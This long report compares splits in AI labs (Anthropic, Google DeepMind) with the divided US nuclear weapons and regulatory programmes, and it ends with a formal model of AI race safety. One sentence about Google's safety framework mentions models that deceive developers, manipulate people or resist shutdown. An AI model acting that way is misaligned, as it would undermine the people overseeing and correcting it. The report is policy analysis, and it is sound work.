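He also announced that Anthropic had slowed its own work, though news reports differ on what was delayed. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in general releases, while *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a delay to the latest model. Amodei himself wrote that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of "at least six weeks" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

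The company had decided its next generation of models needed better alignment, and better protection against theft of their weights (the numbers that make a model work), than it had at the time. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that he could extend it if progress was not good enough by January.

A six-week delay is a substantial concession for a lab. It is more than twice as long as the delay that one safety researcher had expected capabilities teams to resent. Amodei observed that American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led a rival by three months, a six-week delay would use up nearly half of its lead.

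Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the delay was a sacrifice, because they do not know whether Anthropic would otherwise have been ready to start in November. Embedded evaluators might be able to tell them. Acting alone does count in the company's favour. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had read its share filing as meaning that it would admit evaluators on its own but slow down only if the whole industry did.

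The same filing contains the strongest reason to doubt that the restraint will last. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic told investors that its main plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to rivals if that plan fails. A month later, Amodei asked for a limit on the speed of that process. The two positions are compatible if a law restrains everyone, but otherwise Anthropic's business plan conflicts with its safety proposals.

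Critics who want AI to slow down welcomed the November essay but thought it too weak. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The United States does not have that long a lead over China, so Lifland thinks an international agreement is probably necessary, and he would pause AI research as soon as possible to help get one. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) objects to the race to the top. If Anthropic stays at the frontier to set a good example, its rivals have to match its models as well as its safety practices, and Mowshowitz thinks even the best of those practices are inadequate.

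### How the conflict changed

Leaving OpenAI seems to have rid Amodei's group of its worst problem there, distrust of the people in charge. Sharma and Coxon did not publicly accuse Amodei of lying to them, and Hubinger defended Anthropic's intentions while admitting that it had no plan. Neither resignation led to a breakaway company, and no one has publicly tried to remove Amodei. Judged by stability, the split worked well for the people who left.

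Leaving OpenAI did not end the disagreement about speed, because it came from the race between labs as well as from Altman. Anthropic needed the same chips and investors as OpenAI, and success made the problem worse. A small lab well behind the leader can say that its models do little to speed up the field, but Amodei admits that a leading company accelerates everyone, even though it can also do more to raise other companies' standards. He no longer has an opponent in the same company to argue the other side, so the founders have to weigh both sides themselves.

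That makes it harder to form an opposition. At OpenAI, the safety faction knew which decisions it opposed and which executives had made them. At Anthropic, the leaders already share the dissenters' fears, and an employee who wants the company to stop has to argue that its reason for existing is mistaken. Someone who reaches that conclusion may see little point in staying to persuade the others. Coxon left the industry, and much of the case against Anthropic's strategy has since come from safety advocates outside the company.

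Leaving OpenAI therefore partly postponed the conflict until Anthropic was powerful enough to affect the pace of the race. It then returned as a disagreement about strategy instead of a feud between executives, which is healthier because people who trust one another can at least discuss the evidence. But Anthropic now relies on trust in its founders for much of the assurance that its scaling policy once provided. Under the 2023 policy, inadequate safeguards would have obliged Anthropic to keep waiting in January, whereas now its leaders can decide whether the safeguards are good enough.

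## Google: DeepMind's bid for independence and the Ethical AI dispute

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to gain control over how they built AI. The founders of DeepMind, a London lab that Google had bought, wanted similar control but stayed and tried to get it from inside the company. By contrast, Google lost the leaders of a separate team that studied AI's harms.

### DeepMind's terms and the ethics board

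Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to build AGI. Google bought it in January 2014 for $600 million. *DeepMind and Google* describes how Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating terms that would let DeepMind operate separately from Google. Google also agreed to an ethics board. Alex Turner (2026), a safety researcher who resigned over Google's military work, adds in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that Google promised never to use the lab's AI for military or weapons purposes.

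DeepMind would not say who sat on the ethics board. The board reportedly met only once, in 2015. Elon Musk attended, and he helped found OpenAI later that year. Outside overseers need to know what a lab can do, but that knowledge is also useful to anyone thinking of competing with it.

DeepMind's leaders spent years asking Google for more independence. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) summarizes a Wall Street Journal report on the options they proposed, which included a partial spinout and a legal structure used by nonprofit groups. Google's parent company, Alphabet, ended the talks in late April 2021. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

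The founders had little bargaining power. Google owned the lab's code and had covered its losses for years. The founders could have left and raised money elsewhere, as Amodei's group had just done, but DeepMind would have stayed with Google.

In April 2023, under pressure from ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI lab, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined lab. He had lost the argument over DeepMind's structure, but he now ran the development of Google's most important models. In Klepper and Thompson's model, having that much influence is a good reason to stay at a company.

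Hassabis also came to doubt that formal oversight would have worked. Turner quotes his view that an oversight board "probably wouldn't do the right thing" under real pressure. He preferred to rely on mutual trust and a direct role in decisions. Turner replies that a person in that role faces the same pressure with less transparency, and has shares and friendships to protect. OpenAI's board in 2023 doesn't fit either man's view well, because it did act but could not uphold its decision.

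### Gebru, Mitchell and the Ethical AI team

While DeepMind's talks continued, Google was also in a dispute with its Ethical AI team, which Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led jointly. The team studied bias and other harms from AI systems already in use. Gebru has since sharply criticized the movement that worries about AI catastrophes, so she has little in common with most of the safety faction at OpenAI. But like that faction, her team wanted its company to make some sacrifices to reduce harm.

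In 2020, Gebru wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with the linguist Emily Bender and several others. They argued that ever-larger language models use a great deal of energy, absorb prejudice from their training text, and write so fluently that readers assume the models understand. That November, Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names from it.

Gebru asked who had objected and why. She wrote that if Google would not meet her conditions, she would arrange a date to leave. She also emailed an internal group, telling colleagues that their diversity work achieved nothing while leaders were not accountable. Google replied that it accepted her resignation and, citing that email, ended her employment immediately. Gebru says she had not resigned and that Google fired her.

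Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that reviewers needed two weeks and had received the paper a day before its deadline. He also said the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Members of Gebru's team replied that Google seldom enforced the two-week rule. The two sides agree on most of the events, including that Google chose the date Gebru left. They disagree mainly about whether her offer to arrange a leaving date amounted to resigning.

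More than 2,600 Google employees signed a letter of protest. In February 2021 Google also dismissed Mitchell, who had used a program to search her email for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google said she had taken confidential documents and other employees' private data. Samy Bengio, a senior manager who had supported the two women, resigned two months after Mitchell left. In 2026 OpenAI also accused its dismissed safety staff of mishandling information. At both companies, the accusation followed a dispute over what researchers could tell outsiders.

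Gebru opened the Distributed AI Research Institute in December 2021 with $3.7 million, mostly from foundations. Its researchers have used satellite images to study the legacy of apartheid in South African neighbourhoods, and have helped data labellers document their own working conditions. The institute has not become another competitor in AI development. It can publish whatever it likes about Google's models, but it cannot test an unreleased one or object to a launch in advance.

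Gebru's departure made her paper, which came out in March 2021, far better known than it probably would have been if Google had approved it. Google kept the Ethical AI team and appointed a new executive to oversee it, so the company stayed stable even though the team lost its leaders.

### Safety work since the merger

Google DeepMind's safety staff published the Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, it ties safeguards to a model's capabilities. It defines critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection, for instance by helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Staff are meant to test models often enough to notice when one is approaching such a level. Revisions in 2025 covered models that deceive their developers, manipulate people or resist being shut down.

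The safety researchers have also published a long technical plan for making AGI safe and released interpretability tools that outsiders can use.

Google has been less reliable about reporting results. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a short safety report about three weeks later. Sixty British politicians accused the company of breaking a promise it had made at an international summit in Seoul. Google said it was keeping its public commitments.

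In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind was holding back some strategically valuable papers on generative AI for six months. Keeping powerful methods from rivals may slow the AI race a little, but the same review process can suppress an embarrassing result, as was suspected in Gebru's case.

In August 2026 Google moved its 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind and into global affairs. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* describes fears that the team would lose access, independence and some of its ability to detect threats. OpenAI, by contrast, had just moved its safety staff into research, and critics feared a loss of independence in that case too.

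### The Pentagon deal

Military work has tested the founders' original terms most directly. In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles a pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. International Business Times UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reports that Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, which cited global competition for AI leadership. He later said the principles had not changed, but Turner could not reconcile that with the deletion.

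In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to allow any lawful use of their models. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic kept its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and that the Pentagon responded by designating it a supply-chain risk. OpenAI, xAI and others signed classified deals.

Turner spent months trying to stop Google from doing the same. He judged that the company would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but that ten people who were hard to replace might change its mind. He then decided that Jeff Dean, by then chief scientist and co-leader of the Gemini models, might be enough on his own. Dean had signed a 2018 pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons. About 250 colleagues signed Turner's petition asking Dean for help.

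Dean publicly signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic. According to a New York Times report that Turner quotes, the signatures from Google employees added to some officials' fear that Google might back out of a deal, as it had in 2018. This is some evidence that dissent inside a company can affect outsiders' plans even when the company's leaders ignore it.

Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for reviewing contracts. The chief scientist would appoint a seven-member review body, with two seats for the cloud business that sells to governments. The body could delay a contract by no more than 10 days. Leaders could overrule it, but an annual report to all AI staff would record each time they did. The proposal therefore relied more on disclosure than on a veto, and was modest compared with OpenAI's safety committee.

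Hassabis told Turner to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. They never gave him an assessment, and he doesn't know why. Senior managers had meanwhile assured him that Google would not sign the contract, but it did in late April. Turner says the contract's limits on weapons and surveillance are not binding. A Google spokeswoman told The New York Times that the company still believed AI should not be used for either "without appropriate human oversight," according to a later article that traeai reposted.

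This is one side's account, and Turner cannot know all that Dean or Hassabis did privately. He infers from the weak contract that Dean never threatened to leave, but Dean could have made the threat without getting stronger terms. Turner also acknowledges that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an ethics review. So Google's internal checks can sometimes stop a project, though they did not put binding limits on the broader Pentagon deal.

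### From open letters to a union

Google's staff have organized against military work several times. In 2018 they opposed Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google gave up the contract (Nolan, 2026). In 2024 DeepMind workers signed a letter opposing military work, which TIME obtained. The table shows how Google responded to these efforts.

| When | What staff did | What Google did |
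|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Protested and resigned over Project Maven | Let the contract lapse and adopted limits on weapons work |
| 2024 | Nearly 200 DeepMind workers asked it to drop military contracts | Continued military work |
| April 2026 | About 600 employees asked it to refuse classified work | Signed the Pentagon deal |
| May 2026 | DeepMind's London staff asked it to recognize two unions | Declined, but offered mediated talks |
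| Autumn 2026 | DeepMind staff challenged a lifelong ban on criticizing the company | Eased the terms for new staff |

Google had less to lose by refusing the work in 2018. By 2026, several competitors were willing to take it, and Google had seen the government punish Anthropic for holding out.

The London staff wanted Google to restore its ban on weapons and mass-surveillance tools, create independent ethics oversight, and let employees refuse projects on moral grounds, according to Particle.news' *Google DeepMind Staff in London Launch Union Drive Over Military AI Deals*. When talks with management made little progress, the unions applied on November 12 to the Central Arbitration Committee, a British government body that can order a ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) quotes a union official who said managers had treated the talks as "an administrative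 box-ticking exercise." Google said it had acted in good faith throughout.

A union would give employees a voice that does not depend on one famous scientist, but it might not give them a say in the decisions they care about. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports DeepMind's legal position that staff can negotiate over matters such as hours and holiday pay, but not over which contracts or technologies they work on. If that position holds, the union could win the ballot and still have no say over the next Pentagon deal.

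The ban on criticism became public after Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned in October. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she had come to DeepMind to work on electricity grids and objected to Google's contracts with the US and Israeli militaries. She published her employment agreement, which barred her from disparaging the company for life, and dozens of colleagues then discussed the clause on an internal forum. Google replied that under new contracts the clause no longer applies after an employee leaves, according to Jornal 24 Horas' *Funcionários do Google querem ‘revelar a verdade sobre a IA’* (2026). Steinhorn says the company is also looking at amending existing contracts. Staff have won more on this clause, which was embarrassing and easy to change, than on any military contract since 2018.

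### Why DeepMind has had no split like OpenAI's

DeepMind has lost people who went on to compete with it. Suleyman co-founded Inflection AI in 2022, and the former DeepMind researcher Arthur Mensch co-founded Mistral a year later. In August 2026 Dean and three other senior researchers left to start Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation. Google is investing in it and will supply its cloud computing, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Dean said the new company might make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest. Turner was glad that Dean had left but found no public evidence that the Pentagon deal was the reason. No large group has left DeepMind over safety to found a frontier lab.

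A lifelong ban on criticism can hide an argument or the reason for a resignation, but it could hardly hide a breakaway lab like Anthropic, so secrecy cannot explain the absence of one. Secrecy may well explain why DeepMind looked so harmonious before 2026, and why outsiders know much less about its quarrels than about OpenAI's.

Trust probably helped hold DeepMind together, since managers' assurances that Google would refuse the Pentagon's terms gave worried staff a reason to wait. After Google signed, many of these staff stopped trusting its leaders, as Amodei's group had stopped trusting Altman, but they resigned one at a time or joined the union drive. Losing trust is therefore not enough to cause a split. What people object to also matters, because founding another lab would not change how Google's models are used.

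Since 2021, dissatisfied researchers have also been able to join Anthropic instead of founding a similar company. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel prize with Hassabis, joined in June 2026, and two colleagues from his protein research also moved there. Employees told Nolan that people were leaving because rivals were recruiting aggressively, because Google had fallen behind, and because shares in a company about to go public could make them rich. They did not cite safety as a reason. Google had offered some staff large retention bonuses, but its money could no longer reliably keep people once competitors could offer more.

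Before 2021, DeepMind's founders were the people best placed to lead a breakaway, but they were still negotiating with Google and hoped to gain independence while keeping its research funding. Google's wealth and Hassabis's leadership were both present throughout those years, so their effects can't be separated using the record.

On August 5, 2026, Hassabis gave up the chief executive's job to become chairman, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations from California, reporting to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Some London engineers told Nolan they saw this as a loss of independence, while Google said DeepMind would keep its own leadership and research autonomy. The change could eventually help show whether Hassabis held the lab together, since if he did, more groups should leave now that he has stepped back. The timing makes this harder to judge, because Jumper left before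 the announcement, Dean's group left when it was made, and one engineer said reporting lines had been moving away from Hassabis for some time.

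## The US nuclear programme: divisions of 1952 and 1974

Anthropic left OpenAI only six years ago, too recently to judge the long-term effects of a split. The US nuclear programme divided twice in the last century, and its records cover decades. In 1952 the government opened a second nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, to compete with the one at Los Alamos, New Mexico. In 1974 Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which had run the weapons programme and had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. This separated the people who checked reactors from the people who wanted more of them built.

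### The dispute over the hydrogen bomb

Scientists at Los Alamos built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. Edward Teller, who worked there, wanted to build a hydrogen bomb, or "Super", which could be hundreds of times more powerful. He pressed harder for it after the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949.

The AEC asked its General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired, whether to develop the Super as a high priority. "No member of the Committee was willing to endorse this proposal", according to the report quoted in Physics and History's *How did Livermore get invloved anyway?* (2020). Oppenheimer thought the country could rely on atomic bombs, and the committee also had moral objections. President Truman rejected its advice in January 1950.

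The cautious side had lost the main argument before the programme divided. Teller wanted a second laboratory because he thought Los Alamos was working on the hydrogen bomb too slowly and without enough conviction. The acceleration faction broke away in this case, whereas in the usual account of OpenAI and Anthropic the safety faction did.

### A second laboratory

*Creating the Nuclear Weapons Laboratory at Livermore* (Hacker, 1993) traces much of the laboratory's origin to an expensive accelerator project that failed. Barton Hacker, who was the laboratory's own historian, calls the traditional account, in which Teller and his Air Force allies opposed Oppenheimer and a complacent AEC, partisan and incomplete. Ernest Lawrence, who led the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley, had taken over a disused naval air station at Livermore for a giant particle accelerator that would make bomb materials.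 New uranium discoveries and cheaper reactors soon made the machine unnecessary, but the site remained. Young Berkeley physicists had also used it to prepare a successful experiment for a 1951 nuclear test.

When the AEC gave in to pressure for a second laboratory in early 1952, Lawrence could therefore offer a site and a trained staff. Oppenheimer and Gordon Dean, the AEC's chairman, had opposed the idea, but later testified that they changed their minds partly because of this offer. In Klepper and Thompson's terms, Lawrence's failed accelerator project had reduced the cost of starting again.

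Livermore opened that September with 123 people and a projected budget of $600,000, mainly to help Los Alamos with measurements and tests. Its inexperienced designers tried ideas that Los Alamos had passed over. According to *Before Above-Ground Testing Was Banned* (2025), a list by the campaign group Tri-Valley CAREs, the first two devices, in spring 1953, each exploded with the force of about 200 tons of TNT, a small fraction of what an atomic bomb should produce. The list also records the failure of a hydrogen device in April 1954 and the first success in March 1955. Bartman's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory* (2023), an article published by Los Alamos, acknowledges that Los Alamos scientists were gleeful about the early failures.

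The failures hardly slowed Livermore's growth. It had more than a thousand staff and a budget of $14 million before its designs began to work. A company with three failed products would have had to persuade investors to stay, but Livermore's only customer wanted a second laboratory and kept paying for it.

The dates cast doubt on a view among historians, reported by Washington Monthly, that competition between the laboratories gave America the hydrogen bomb sooner. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found the crucial design idea in early 1951. Los Alamos, which Teller considered too slow, tested the first full hydrogen bomb in November 1952, only two months after Livermore opened. The prospect of a rival may have hurried Los Alamos a little. Newspapers wrongly credited Livermore with the bomb, which added to the resentment.

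### More designs and more reasons to test

Livermore's influence on later weapons was much larger. The two laboratories held more than 50 formal design competitions during the Cold War, according to the National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015). The laboratories made hydrogen bombs small enough to fit on missiles, including submarine-launched missiles. In 1956 Teller shocked a naval conference by promising a one-megaton warhead less than a tenth the size of any existing weapon of that power. Livermore designed it, and the Navy deployed it on Polaris missiles in 1960.

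Sybil Francis studied the rivalry between Los Alamos and Livermore for her doctoral thesis, *Warhead politics*. She describes two laboratories with nearly identical missions that took different approaches, partly because of an informal rule against duplicating each other's work. Livermore, as the newcomer, had to offer something Los Alamos did not. In the late 1980s one Livermore scientist joked to the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, "The Soviets are the competition, but Los Alamos is the enemy." Francis concluded that the rivalry between the laboratories drove innovation in the arms race at least as much as competition with the Soviet Union did, according to Philosophy of Science Portal's *Laid-Back in the Lab, Maybe, but They Spurred the Weapons Race* (2011), which reposts a news article about her work.

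The two influences are hard to measure separately, because the armed forces wanted smaller warheads anyway and would have asked a single laboratory for them. But the history suggests a limit to evaporative cooling. After losing its most impatient critic, Los Alamos competed with the laboratory he had helped to found rather than becoming more cautious, and both produced new weapons for decades.

New designs also needed tests. The United States carried out 1,032 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992, many of them to explore new concepts. Two design teams with different ideas had more to try out than one, although nobody can say how many tests a single laboratory would have wanted. Both laboratories also had an interest in keeping testing legal. Teller and Lawrence went to the White House in 1957 to argue against a test ban, and in the 1980s the laboratories' leaders told Congress that they still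 needed tests to keep the stockpile reliable. Because the leaders agreed with each other, the best-known check on the laboratories came from inside one of them, when Ray Kidder, a physicist at Livermore, told Congress that he disagreed.

### What rivals noticed

While testing continued, the laboratories reviewed each other's work only occasionally, often after a test had failed. Tests provided clearer evidence than colleagues' opinions. But some of these reviews mattered a great deal. Livermore spent years developing an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear bomb, and Los Alamos showed that the concept was not feasible. Los Alamos had the expertise to check the claim and no stake in its success, which gave it the kind of motive the advocates model relies on.

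Outsiders also benefited from having two laboratories. Gusterson told Washington Monthly that when he wanted to know what was wrong with a project at one laboratory, he asked people at the other. Teller similarly said during a dispute in the 1970s that the laboratories needed each other "to keep each other honest".

A rival lab also has a reason to exaggerate a design's flaws. Washington Monthly gives the example of the W88, a Los Alamos warhead for submarine missiles. Livermore scientists reviewed the design near the end of the Cold War and advised against building it because they thought it was unsafe. The magazine says they were wrong and Los Alamos took the advice as an insult. But three independent physicists also had doubts about the W88 in 1990, so its safety was less settled than the magazine implies.

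### The 1990 panel on warhead safety

In May 1990 weapons scientists unanimously told a Senate subcommittee that the Air Force should take a short-range missile, the SRAM-A, off bombers kept ready for immediate take-off. Their testimony was impromptu and seemed to surprise both the Energy and Defense departments, the Roanoke Times (1990) reported. A fire or crash could scatter plutonium or even set off a nuclear explosion. Time magazine reported that three types of warhead, including the W88, had safety problems and together made up about 10 percent of the US stockpile.

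The House Armed Services Committee appointed a panel of three physicists, led by Sidney Drell of Stanford University. *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), the panel's report, found that serious problems had gone unattended for at least a decade after experts knew of them. People had repeatedly raised concerns about the SRAM-A missile since 1974. It came off alert in 1990, within months of the public disclosure.

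Detecting faults was only part of the difficulty, because safety improvements also spread slowly. Engineers at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for a warhead's non-nuclear parts, developed a much safer electrical system in 1972. It first entered the stockpile in 1977, and by the start of 1990 only about half of US weapons had it. Military requirements generally took priority over safety, and money for improvements went first to new weapons. The officers who chaired two of the main safety groups came from the service that would use the weapon, so they had to question their own employer's plans. The panel did acknowledge that no US weapon had ever produced an accidental nuclear explosion.

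The W88 warhead shows how competition could work against safety. Insensitive explosive is much less likely to detonate in a fire or crash, but it has only about two-thirds of the energy of the ordinary kind, so a warhead that uses it has to be heavier and larger. According to the National Academies, the W88 contest particularly emphasized reducing size. The winning warhead used the ordinary explosive and sat close to a rocket motor whose propellant could also detonate. The panel wanted an urgent review of whether to redesign the missile, though it did not declare the warhead unsafe.

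Competition had also helped to produce the insensitive explosive and other safety features. The laboratories competed to meet the armed forces' requests, which for much of the Cold War were mainly for high yield in a small warhead. The panel wanted the government to hold a new competition for warheads "as safe as physically possible" and decide afterwards whether their extra weight was acceptable.

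It also recommended a red team for every weapons system. Los Alamos and Livermore would each chair the nuclear part of the review of the other's designs. If a red team and the designers could not agree, the team could take the dispute to the secretaries of defense and energy. The designers would have to prove that a weapon was safe, rather than the critics having to prove it unsafe.

### Review after testing stopped

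After the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, the laboratories could no longer settle arguments by testing, and they came to rely much more on each other. The table, which draws on the National Academies, shows how the reviews changed.

| Period | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| Before 1992 | Occasional reviews, especially after failed tests |
| 1996–97 | Two independent teams, one based at each laboratory, assessed the same warhead, the W76 |
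| From 2003 | The law required red teams with members from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia to challenge each yearly assessment |
| From 2008 | A team at the other laboratory assessed each warhead with its own computer models and reported to the director responsible for it |

Los Alamos and Livermore keep separate computer codes for simulating an explosion so that they are less likely to miss the same faults. If each laboratory misses one fault in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one in a hundred. If they used the same code, an error in it could mislead both every time. Some observers worry that this independence is weakening, because staff now move between the laboratories and officials encourage the sharing of methods.

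Good review also depends on timing. In the 2000s the government asked both laboratories to design a new, more reliable warhead. Officials saw the finished proposals before the laboratories' experts could criticize each other's designs or answer criticism. According to the National Academies, the contest produced innovative designs but left "deep resentments". The Academies want scientists to exchange such criticism among themselves first. They also report that the 1996–97 exercise, the most thorough review of its kind, gave way to smaller ones that seemed less cumbersome.

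### One agency with two duties

Civilian nuclear power had a different conflict of interest. A 1954 law made the AEC responsible for both encouraging nuclear power and regulating its safety, according to the *History* of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which now regulates reactors. The AEC tried to protect the public without imposing requirements that would hold back a new industry. Its safety staff therefore worked for commissioners who also wanted the industry to grow, much as OpenAI's safety staff now report to an executive responsible for research.

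The conflict became public over emergency core cooling. A reactor's fuel stays dangerously hot even after the chain reaction stops. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system must flood the core before the fuel melts. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested this on a small model with an electrically heated core. Steam pressure kept the emergency water out, and most of it escaped through the break. The result surprised the researchers and cast doubt on calculations the AEC used to license reactors. It did not prove that real systems would fail, because the model differed from a real reactor in size and layout.

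The AEC issued interim requirements in June 1971. Outside critics, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, thought them too weak, and the AEC agreed to public hearings. The hearings began in January 1972, took up 135 days over a year and a half, and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. Researchers from Idaho and from Oak Ridge, an AEC laboratory in Tennessee, testified that they too had doubts about the requirements. The AEC had paid for their research, but their doubts got a full public hearing only because outsiders challenged the requirements.

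Milton Shaw, who ran the AEC's reactor development, controlled the money for much of this safety research. He considered ordinary reactors a mature technology and gave priority to a newer type. In *how milton shaw blew nuclear safety* (2010), a post on the blog Nuclear Green, the son of an Oak Ridge scientist recalls that his father worked on reactor accidents from 1960 to 1964, then saw early signs of pressure from Shaw and looked for another subject. This family recollection is weak evidence by itself, but it illustrates how a researcher can abandon safety work without leaving the laboratory, a kind of exit that would not show up in staff numbers.

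Alvin Weinberg, Oak Ridge's director, later recalled a congressman telling him that if he was worried about reactor safety, it might be time for him to leave nuclear energy. Weinberg lost his post in 1973. He had also championed a competing reactor design, so his concern about safety may not have been the only reason.

The objectors won small but important changes in the final requirements that the AEC issued in December 1973, such as a lower limit on the temperature that the metal around the fuel could reach in an accident. By then Dixy Lee Ray, the AEC's new chairman, had taken safety research away from Shaw's division. But the hearings had also led many people to stop trusting the AEC to judge an industry it was promoting.

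### The 1974 separation and Three Mile Island

The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the AEC. The NRC took over licensing and safety, and a new development agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy, took over reactor research and the weapons laboratories. Safety was only one motive. The oil crisis had made the government want to develop energy faster, and the act gave the people in charge of that work their own agency. The law also gave the NRC a research office so it could check some of the industry's claims itself.

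Most of the NRC's early staff came from the AEC's regulatory side and brought their habits with them. Four years after the NRC began work, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania and cooling water drained away. The emergency cooling started automatically, but the operators misread the situation and reduced it, which made the accident much worse. About half of the core melted, although little radiation escaped. The accident began with a small leak, whereas the great dispute of the early 1970s had been about the sudden rupture of a large pipe.

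The NRC had received a warning from the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where a similar valve had stuck in 1977 and operators had made a similar mistake before catching it. James Creswell, an NRC inspector, had tried to interest his superiors in the plant's problems. No clear warning reached the operators in Pennsylvania, which suggests that an independent regulator can also ignore its own dissenters.

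President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate. It concluded that the NRC, with its existing organization, staff and attitudes, could not ensure an acceptable level of safety. It found that some of the AEC's promotional outlook had survived, and that the NRC paid too much attention to whether equipment met the rules and too little to the people operating it. The commission recommended replacing the five commissioners with a single administrator. Carter kept the five but gave the chairman more power.

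The accident shows that removing a conflict of interest does not by itself make a regulator competent or attentive. It does not show that the separation was a mistake, because the AEC might have done worse. Critics have since also complained that the NRC is so cautious that it prevents useful reactors from being built. In 2024 Congress told it to revise its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power.

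### The comparison with AI firms

OpenAI's split resembles the 1952 division much more than the 1974 one, because each company still has to check its own work. A rival can expose weaknesses, as Los Alamos did with the X-ray laser, and AI firms have begun to test one another's models. But Anthropic cannot stop OpenAI from releasing a model, whereas the NRC can refuse a reactor a licence. METR and similar evaluators are closer to the NRC in purpose, since they do not sell models, but they lack its legal powers and largely depend on the labs for access.

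The comparison with Los Alamos and Livermore also fails in an important way, because one government funded and directed both laboratories. It could make them share the results of failed tests, order one to review the other's designs, and decide whether the laboratories would compete to design a smaller warhead or a safer one. Both had the same customer, so neither could win business from the other by skipping a safety check. AI firms have different investors, compete for sales, and have commercial reasons to hide their methods and failures.

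The government could also stop both laboratories at once, so when it ended nuclear testing in 1992, neither had to worry that the other would continue and take the lead. Nobody has that authority over OpenAI and Anthropic unless a government takes it by law, and even a US law would not bind their Chinese competitors. The US government had the same problem in the Cold War, when it could command its own laboratories but had to negotiate with the Soviet Union.

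## What rival firms did to the race and to safety practice

Without a common authority like the one over Los Alamos and Livermore, a split between AI labs could make AI more dangerous by leading every lab to hurry. It could also make AI safer if the rivals copied each other's precautions or found each other's mistakes.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability level, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety, wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.8, its AI succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise causes a disaster. Once a team has won, the losers' safety levels don't affect that probability.

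A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. The value it places on a rival's success depends on enmity: with no enmity, a rival's success is as good as its own, and with an enmity of 1, it is as bad as a disaster. The result also depends on how widely capability varies. When the variation is large, capability mostly decides the race, but when it is small, a team can overtake a rival by skimping on safety.

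Suppose that capability ranges from 0 to 1, enmity is 0.5, and no team knows any team's capability, including its own. With two teams, complete safety is stable, because neither team gains by cutting safety if the other doesn't. A team that cut its safety by one percentage point would be one point more likely to win, and winning instead of losing is worth 0.5 to it. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI would be one point more likely to cause a disaster, which cancels out the gain.

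With three teams, each expects to win only a third of the time, so its own carelessness is less likely to matter. Cutting safety still improves its chances of winning as much as before, so the teams keep cutting until their safety level is two thirds. The chance of disaster rises from 0 to 33 percent. In general, with n teams, enmity e and capability between 0 and µ, the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en.

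The table applies the paper's formulas to this example and to teams that know more about capability.

| Race | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Three teams, enmity 0.5 | 33% | 63% | 53% |
| Three teams, enmity 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |

A split adds a team, and probably enmity too if the founders left because they distrusted their old leaders. Armstrong and colleagues think that persuading teams to merge would usually help most. They think dividing a team would help only in very specific situations, and only if the two halves could somehow forget each other's capabilities. Amodei's group had built GPT-3, so it knew OpenAI's capabilities very well.

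As an exception, adding a team can lower the risk of disaster when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. If capability ranges from 0 to 5 and enmity is 0.5, a third team lowers the chance of disaster from 3 percent to 1.6 percent. This happens because only weak teams cut corners on safety in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against more opponents.

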